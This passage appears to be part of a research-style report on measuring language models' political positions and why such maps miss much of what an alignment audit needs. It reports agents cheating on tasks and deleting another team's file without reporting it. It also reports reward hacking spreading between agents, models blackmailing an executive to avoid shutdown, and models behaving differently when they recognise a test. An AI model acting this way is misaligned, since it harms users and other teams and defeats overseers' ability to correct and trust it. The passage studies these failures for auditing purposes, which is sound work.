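Rewording a prompt, changing its language and assigning a persona all shift a model's position, so some researchers no longer treat that position as a single point. Aldahoul and colleagues, for instance, treat each model as having many answer patterns, one for each role or wording. This is a stronger claim than saying that measurements contain error, which would mean that each prompt gives an imperfect estimate of one true position. On their view, a model's position under a conservative persona is as real as its position without a persona.

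*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 200,000 invented personas and plotted their Political Compass position under each one. By the study's measure, Mistral 7B's positions covered about 26% of the political space and Llama 3.1 8B's about 35%. The researchers caution that these distributions describe how models respond to the personas and don't estimate the opinions of any real population.

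*Political Plasticity* (2026) uses "plasticity" to mean how far a model changes its answers in response to the information it receives. It reports large and consistent differences between models. Some moved as expected when given politically slanted information, while others moved little or in surprising ways. Two models with the same default position could therefore respond very differently to the same user.

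A prompt without a persona is still only one of many contexts in which a model's position can be measured. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires. With the usual prompt, all six leaned left on all three. When the same questions came from someone who identified as a conservative Republican, the answers changed substantially. If models normally assume that someone with a list of political questions is a progressive academic, part of the usual leftward lean could be an attempt to please that person. The shift is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model could adapt to a stated identity without assuming one when none is given.

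The average and spread of a model's positions depend on how much weight each context gets. For example, a model might be at −1.0 without a persona, −1.8 with a progressive user and +1.2 with a conservative one. With equal weights, the average is −0.53 and the standard deviation is 1.27. If 90% of real conversations have no persona and the rest are split equally between the other two contexts, the average is −0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.52. Testing personas chosen to cover the map can therefore show the range of a model's positions, but finding its usual position requires data on actual use.

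### How to report a position

A useful report separates the uncertainty about an average from the variation around it. Suppose an auditor tests a model under ten wordings, and the ten positions have an average of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average is 0.30/√10, or about 0.09. If the ten wordings are a fair sample of reasonable ones, the report could look like this:

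| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Exact model version, date, English, temperature 1, no persona |
| Items and format | 60 statements with four options, in both orders |
| Prompt set | Ten wordings, published in full |
| Average position | −0.60 |
| 95% interval for the average | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Standard deviation between wordings | 0.30 |
| Range where one new wording would probably land | −1.31 to 0.11 |
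| Other languages | French −0.95, Spanish −0.40, each with its own interval |
| Personas | Progressive −1.70, conservative +1.40 |
| Missing answers | 4%, treated as missing |

The interval for the average gets narrower as the auditor adds prompts, but the range for a new wording doesn't shrink much, because the model's position varies with the wording. In this example, the auditor can be fairly sure that the model is left of centre on average. Another researcher using a single prompt could still find it slightly to the right, and both results would be correct.

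This interval applies only to the 60 statements. An auditor who wants to generalize to other political questions also has to account for the choice of statements. One way is to repeatedly draw 60 of them at random with replacement and recalculate the position each time. The language study used this method to check whether its results depended on a few statements.

Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings, which two experts should first check for equivalence. The auditor should choose them before seeing any results, because otherwise it would be easy to keep the ones that make a product look moderate. Agreement between wordings, such as the kappa of about 0.7 that Aldahoul and colleagues reported, is also useful, but it doesn't measure how far the position moves.

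To compare two models, the auditor should test both under the same prompts and calculate the difference between their positions for each prompt. Some wordings move every model the same way, and these shifts cancel out in the difference. If model A is to the left of model B under all ten wordings, the ranking is fairly secure even when the ranges of their positions overlap. If A is to the left under only six, the auditor should report a tie.

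## What a position leaves out of an alignment audit

An alignment audit checks whether a model will act as its developers and users intend, including under pressure and when the stakes are high. Auditors have to find behavior like that in the case studies Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published in July 2026, in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for AI monitoring. A model's position on a map of values can contribute to an audit, mainly by showing that the model has changed, but it leaves out most of what an auditor needs to know.

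### Detecting change between versions

An auditor who gives the same items to two versions of a model can see immediately whether the answers have changed. The journalist Maxim Lott does this on the website *Tracking AI*, where many models take the Political Compass every day.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed how large such a change can be. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, each about one narrow subject. One set had 200 questions on economics, with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. Another had 100 questions about music, with answers that preferred either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop. The music answers mentioned no parties, politicians or policies, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The trained models then took the Political Compass,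 with the answer options in both orders:

| Training data | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Economics, left-leaning | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Economics, balanced | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Economics, right-leaning | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Economics, right-leaning, in a chatbot's tone | +1.38 | −5.95 |
| Music, pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.63 | −8.82 |
| Music, country | +3.38 | +6.10 |

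A hundred answers about music moved the model about 18 points, from deep in the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. In the test by Röttger and colleagues, rewording the prompt moved GPT-3.5 by about three points. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the original model agreed most with the Greens (86%) and the country-music model with the far-right AfD (89%). The country-music model scored one point higher on a standard maths test, so a developer who checked only general ability would have noticed nothing wrong.

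Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers and then answers other questions as that person. Six language models that weren't shown the intended labels chose the same ones 92% of the time, across the music answers and a set of forced-choice options, so the cultural association is easy to pick up. But the researchers haven't tested this explanation inside the network. They also trained only one model per data set, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

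The compass is more reliable for detecting a shift than for measuring its size. In the table's compass scores, training on balanced economics answers moved the model slightly further right than training on right-leaning ones. Two other tests gave the opposite order. In free-text answers on ten kinds of topic unrelated to economics, the right-leaning data moved the model 0.20 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and the balanced data moved it 0.05. When the model had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, it chose the left-wing one 70% of the time before training, 59% after the balanced data and 42% after the right-leaning data. The compass scores may differ from these results because they use only the most probable answer to each statement, so a small change in probability can reverse an answer.

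Training can also change answering habits that have nothing to do with politics. The model trained on right-leaning economics became much more likely to pick whichever option came first. The forced-choice test originally always listed the right-wing option first, and the share of left-wing choices appeared to fall by 38 percentage points, compared with 27 when the results were averaged over both orders.

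The same study found changes that a political map could easily miss. After training on 50 pieces of marketing advice for food supplements, which were persuasive in tone but made no false claims, the model pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions (its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). It also supported a user who had stopped taking antipsychotic medication. The Political Compass has no item about medication. Graham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method. They chose the topics beforehand, so they can't detect a shift on a topic nobody thought of. An auditor can reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of the new version's ordinary replies alongside the old version's.

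### Values that every model shares

Scaling methods place respondents by their differences, so an item that everyone answers the same way has no effect on the map. Suppose four models answer five questions about what they would support or do:

| | Raise income tax | Lengthen prison sentences | Cut immigration | Warn a customer about a dangerous fault | Help a manager hide a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
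| Model A | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model B | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first three items put the models at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last two add nothing to the distance between any pair. Suppose four other models give the same answers on tax, prisons and immigration, but all of them would keep quiet about the fault and help to hide the fraud. They are also placed at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the two maps are identical even though only the first group is fit to release.

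This happens with every method described so far. PCA subtracts each column's average, which turns a unanimous column into zeros. In an IRT model, the best fit for a unanimous yes pushes the cutpoint so far out that everyone's predicted probability is 1, so the item doesn't affect anyone's position. NOMINATE drops unanimous votes before it starts. Ignoring these items makes sense in testing, because an exam question that every pupil gets right doesn't help to rank them. But an auditor often cares most about the items on which all acceptable models should agree.

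A lean that all models share can disappear in the same way. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and measured how much emphasis each reply gave to the arguments on either side. Using an existing list of 243 arguments written by a professional debater, they recorded which arguments each reply asserted, which ones remained when the model had to shorten its answer to as few as 50 words, and how many words each argument received. By all three measures, every model favoured the libertarian side on social questions and the left on economic ones. If an analyst standardised these eight models' positions to an average of 0, some would appear on the right.

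The shared lean is visible in that study because the list of arguments is a fixed reference point outside the sample. The list isn't neutral, though, because it has slightly more arguments for the libertarian and left-wing sides. The researchers allow for this by reporting each model's gap from that baseline. A reply may also give more space to one side because that side's arguments are better.

The simplest way to recover shared values is to publish how many models gave each answer, before any scaling, and compare the answers with a standard set in advance. For an item about hiding a fraud, the standard could be that no model ever agrees. Adding respondents who disagree, such as a model deliberately trained to misbehave, would also return the item to the map. The map would then show how far each model is from the misbehaving one, but the auditor would still need a standard for how far is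 enough.

### Failures too rare to move an average

Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to 75% of items, which all have a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of magnitude 2. Its position is −0.549. If something makes it give the left-wing answer only 25% of the time in one conversation in a thousand, its average position becomes −0.548. No auditor would notice a change of 0.001, but if a product had a million conversations a day, the model would behave this way in a thousand of them.

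Many of the failures that matter in an audit are individual events, and the relevant quantity is how often they happen. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes the share of runs in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

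The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company can also differ. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that a model that cheats when little depends on the result may also cheat when a lot does. The concern is reasonable, but the tracker's figures for ordinary tasks don't test it.

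These rates are themselves averages, so a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario gets the same score as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second model's failure is easier to reproduce and probably easier to fix, so an auditor should look at each scenario separately.

A cheating rate can also change greatly with the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the rate reached 94% when the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A test of single agents would badly underestimate how often they cheat in such a network.

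Questionnaires are much cheaper than these tests, so it would be useful to know whether a model's position predicts its cheating rate. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two. The safety prediction by Ye and colleagues comes closest, but their benchmark didn't measure cheating by agents. The data for a first attempt may already exist, since Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks also include one on ideological bias, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

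Such a comparison would give a clear result only if the relationship were strong. The tracker has cheating rates for 20 models. If the models were independent, chance alone would give a correlation further from zero than 0.44 about one time in 20. If shared training makes them equivalent to ten independent models, that threshold rises to 0.63. A correlation beyond the threshold might still only reflect differences between companies, because a company that trains its agents carefully may also train them to give certain political answers.

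For now, the only way to learn how often a model fails is to count failures in many runs. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, an auditor who does 1,000 runs has a 10% chance of seeing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. Random testing is too slow for the rarest failures, so auditors also have to search for situations that provoke them.

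Someone or something also has to recognise each failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a language model that reads the complete record of an agent's reasoning and actions and marks steps that break the task's rules. The institute checked this monitor against cases of cheating found by hand. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

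### Stated answers and conduct

A map based on a questionnaire would still be informative about conduct if models described themselves accurately. The questionnaire by Contreras about language models' own habits was a direct test of this. For the behavioural half of the study, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests that gave a model the chance to show one of the five traits, and collected five replies to each from all 25 models. This produced 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Contreras then compared each model's description of itself with the ratings of its replies:

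| Trait | Correlation of self-description with people's ratings | With language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness (refuses, stays cautious) | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness (gives original, confident opinions) | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 |

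Unreliable ratings explain only part of the low average. Contreras estimated that noise in people's ratings would limit even a perfect self-description to a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet the models' descriptions of their own guardedness did not help predict those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, though the self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

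With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise; the interval for boldness, for example, is −0.33 to 0.47. The average is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18. Contreras also notes that 20 requests may have been too few to bring out the behaviour. None of the five traits is political, so a model's answers about taxes could still predict what it writes about taxes. The persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues is closer to that question and also discouraging, because measured positions seemed to predict little about how ordinary conversations ended.

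On responsiveness, the first row of the table, a model's self-description agreed fairly well with ratings by language-model judges but not with people's ratings of the same kind of replies. An auditor who checked the questionnaire only against language models would have concluded that it worked. The evidence for this difference is one borderline statistical test, but it costs little to have people rate a sample as well.

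The gap also appears when a model knows a rule and breaks it. The AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Some saw the problem beforehand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. If asked, it would probably have told an auditor that such actions were unacceptable.

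#### One model in two products

A model's conduct can also depend on where people use it. In October 2026 the research team Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US elections, three times each, and told them not to evade the question. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its own. These percentages exclude 313 refusals by GPT-6.1 Sol and 375 by Grok 4.7, out of 1,437 answers each.

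Convovo had used the APIs that developers build products with. The ChatGPT and Grok chat apps refused to answer the same question, so a voter using them would have had no recommendation. When the team switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections. Because the team made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one made the difference. Either way, "picks Republicans 92% of the time" describes Grok under only one set of conditions.

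#### Measuring what models write

Some researchers measure writing that people read instead of questionnaire answers. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, biographies of more conservative politicians seemed to have more conservative authors, and this slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia.

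Grokipedia moves the biographies of the most liberal politicians to the left and those of the most conservative politicians to the right. A single position for the encyclopedia would show some lean to the right but not the wider gap between the two groups, because the shifts partly cancel out.

A model can also treat two sides differently without taking either side. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, sent models matched requests about opposing subjects, such as capitalism and socialism. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam in the same way and offered a more qualified critique. Neither reply would count as an opinion on a left–right questionnaire.

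Phan and colleagues had a language model compare the two replies in each pair for one-sided framing. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistency, and the best existing model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47%. Despite its name, a second score, Helpfulness Consistency, averages the helpfulness of all the replies, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same 50% as a model that half-helps both. An auditor should also report the difference in helpfulness between the sides.

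### Which value wins

Most questionnaires cover values one at a time, but an AI system can endorse two values that sometimes conflict. Suppose two systems both agree that an assistant should follow its operator's instructions and that it should protect users from harm, and they get the same position. In scenarios where the operator's instructions would harm a user, one system protects the user 90% of the time and the other 30%. Their positions don't reflect this difference because a standard scaling model adds up the evidence from separate answers and has no term for conflicts between values.

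*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind. In one scenario, a model has the goal of serving American interests and learns that a company executive called Kyle is about to shut it down. It also finds emails about an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Models that chose blackmail often recognised the ethical problem and then gave the assigned goal priority. One called its plan an "ethical gray area" before going ahead. These models might well have given the right answer to an item asking whether blackmail is wrong.

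Auditors can measure such priorities by making the model choose. If the choices follow a logistic curve, then

P(choose A over B) = F(u_A − u_B),

where u_A and u_B are the weights the model gives to the two outcomes in that situation. The model that protects the user 90% of the time has a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in favour of the user, and the other has a gap of −0.8. This is close to the formula for a vote in a legislature, but the result is a weight for each outcome instead of a position for each respondent.

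Varying the amounts gives an *exchange rate*. For example, if a model is equally likely to save one person from group A or ten people from group B, it values a life in group A ten times as highly. Phan and colleagues used an existing method of this kind on a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and found that it valued the lives of every non-white group they tested well below those of white people. After they trained the model to treat opposing political subjects alike, it valued the groups' lives much more equally. Few models would agree that some races' lives are worth more, so a direct question would probably have missed this difference.

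Most models rarely face trade-offs between lives in ordinary use, and their answers to questions about them are still only stated choices. A better test for an agent would put two of its real instructions in conflict during a task, vary the stakes on each side, and look for the point where its behaviour switches.

### Training to the test

Any published test can end up in a model's training, deliberately or not. A developer can also train on cases that resemble the test, as Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on replies that resisted the temptation to misbehave.

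| Training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test's nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but didn't reduce it in separate automated audits that covered other situations. Training on the advice data did better on those audits as well, with a twenty-eighth of the text. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only explains the right thing to do. Kutasov and colleagues think this works because it teaches reasons instead of a correct response to one kind of scenario. They call direct training on test-like cases risky because it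 makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

The same thing could easily happen to a political map. The Political Compass statements are public, so a developer could train a model to give balanced answers to all of them. The model would move to the centre of the map, but its replies to other political questions might hardly change. A score near the centre is weak evidence of moderation if the developer had a reason to aim for it. The fine-tuning study by Graham and colleagues shows the opposite risk, that a model's compass score can move even though nobody trained it on political questions.

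A model may also answer differently because it recognises a test. Earlier research found that models drift towards socially desirable answers in long questionnaires, and Contreras attributes this to models picking up signs that they are being evaluated. The way a question addresses the model can matter too. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so an auditor who tests a model only under its product name could miss some misbehaviour.

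The usual protection is to keep test items private, as Gray Swan does. For a political map, an auditor could write a second set of statements on the same topics, test both sets on people to check that they measure the same thing, and compare the model's two positions. Suppose a model is at −0.1 on the public statements and −0.8 on the private ones, each with a standard error of 0.2. The difference of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.28, so it is too large to put down to chance. The auditor can also make the test harder to recognize by hiding the items in ordinary requests, such as one to edit a speech on the minimum wage.

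### Looking for ideology in the activations

If a model's answers can mislead, an auditor might hope to read its values from the network instead. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, connected the network directly to the scale that political scientists use for Congress. The study looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a network that pass information between words. A *linear probe* takes the activations of a head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

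estimated score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c.

Zhang chose the weights that best predicted DW-NOMINATE scores. These weights define a direction inside the network, and Zhang shifted the activations along it, as Tam did in the study of tweets.

Zhang tried this on three tasks: detecting political bias, simulating voting preferences, and rewriting text to remove bias. The directions carried over well to detecting bias but less well to simulating voting preferences. Zhang concludes that the network represents political ideology in several partly separate ways. The interventions also affected liberal and conservative outputs differently.

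Intervening on a model's activations can provide evidence that no questionnaire can. If changing activations that correlate with ideology changes the model's output, that is evidence that they affect its behaviour, whereas the correlation alone could be a by-product. A probe can also run while a model does ordinary work, without a questionnaire item that might reveal the test. However, an auditor needs access to the network's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

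But a probe fitted to legislators' scores, like Tam's classifier, tracks other people's politics rather than the model's own. The weaker result on voting is another reason for caution, because voting is the task most like the questionnaires used to make political maps. If a direction doesn't reliably control simulated votes, it can't be the only source of a model's political position.

The probe also misses whatever the scale used to fit it leaves out. DW-NOMINATE drops votes on which nearly everyone agrees, so the direction contains no information about values that all legislators share, and congressional votes don't cover cheating on programming tasks. An auditor would do better to fit a probe to the failures themselves, using activations from runs in which a model cheated and runs in which it didn't. The auditor would still need to check that the probe works in new scenarios, for the same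 reason that Kutasov and colleagues needed separate audits.

### One instrument among several

Researchers who map values can fairly reply that they never meant their maps to replace the rest of an audit, and that a partial measurement can still be useful. No other instrument is complete either. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that even audits with tools such as Petri, which test models' behaviour directly, only approximate misalignment in the real world. Kutasov and colleagues say their own methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

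A map also takes less work to produce than a test of behavior. Running the Political Compass in both answer orders takes 124 questions, while Contreras needed 2,500 replies and 151 paid raters to measure five habits. A developer can therefore map every new version and keep the larger tests for versions that look different. The map also directly measures part of the problem for anyone mainly concerned with political slant in a product.

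This defence works only if auditors interpret the two results differently. Suppose 10% of updates introduce a serious problem, and the system's position on the map moves noticeably after half of those updates and after 10% of harmless ones. When the position moves, the probability of a serious problem rises from 10% to 36%, which justifies a closer look. When it stays still, the probability falls only to 6%, so the developer still needs to run the other tests before release.
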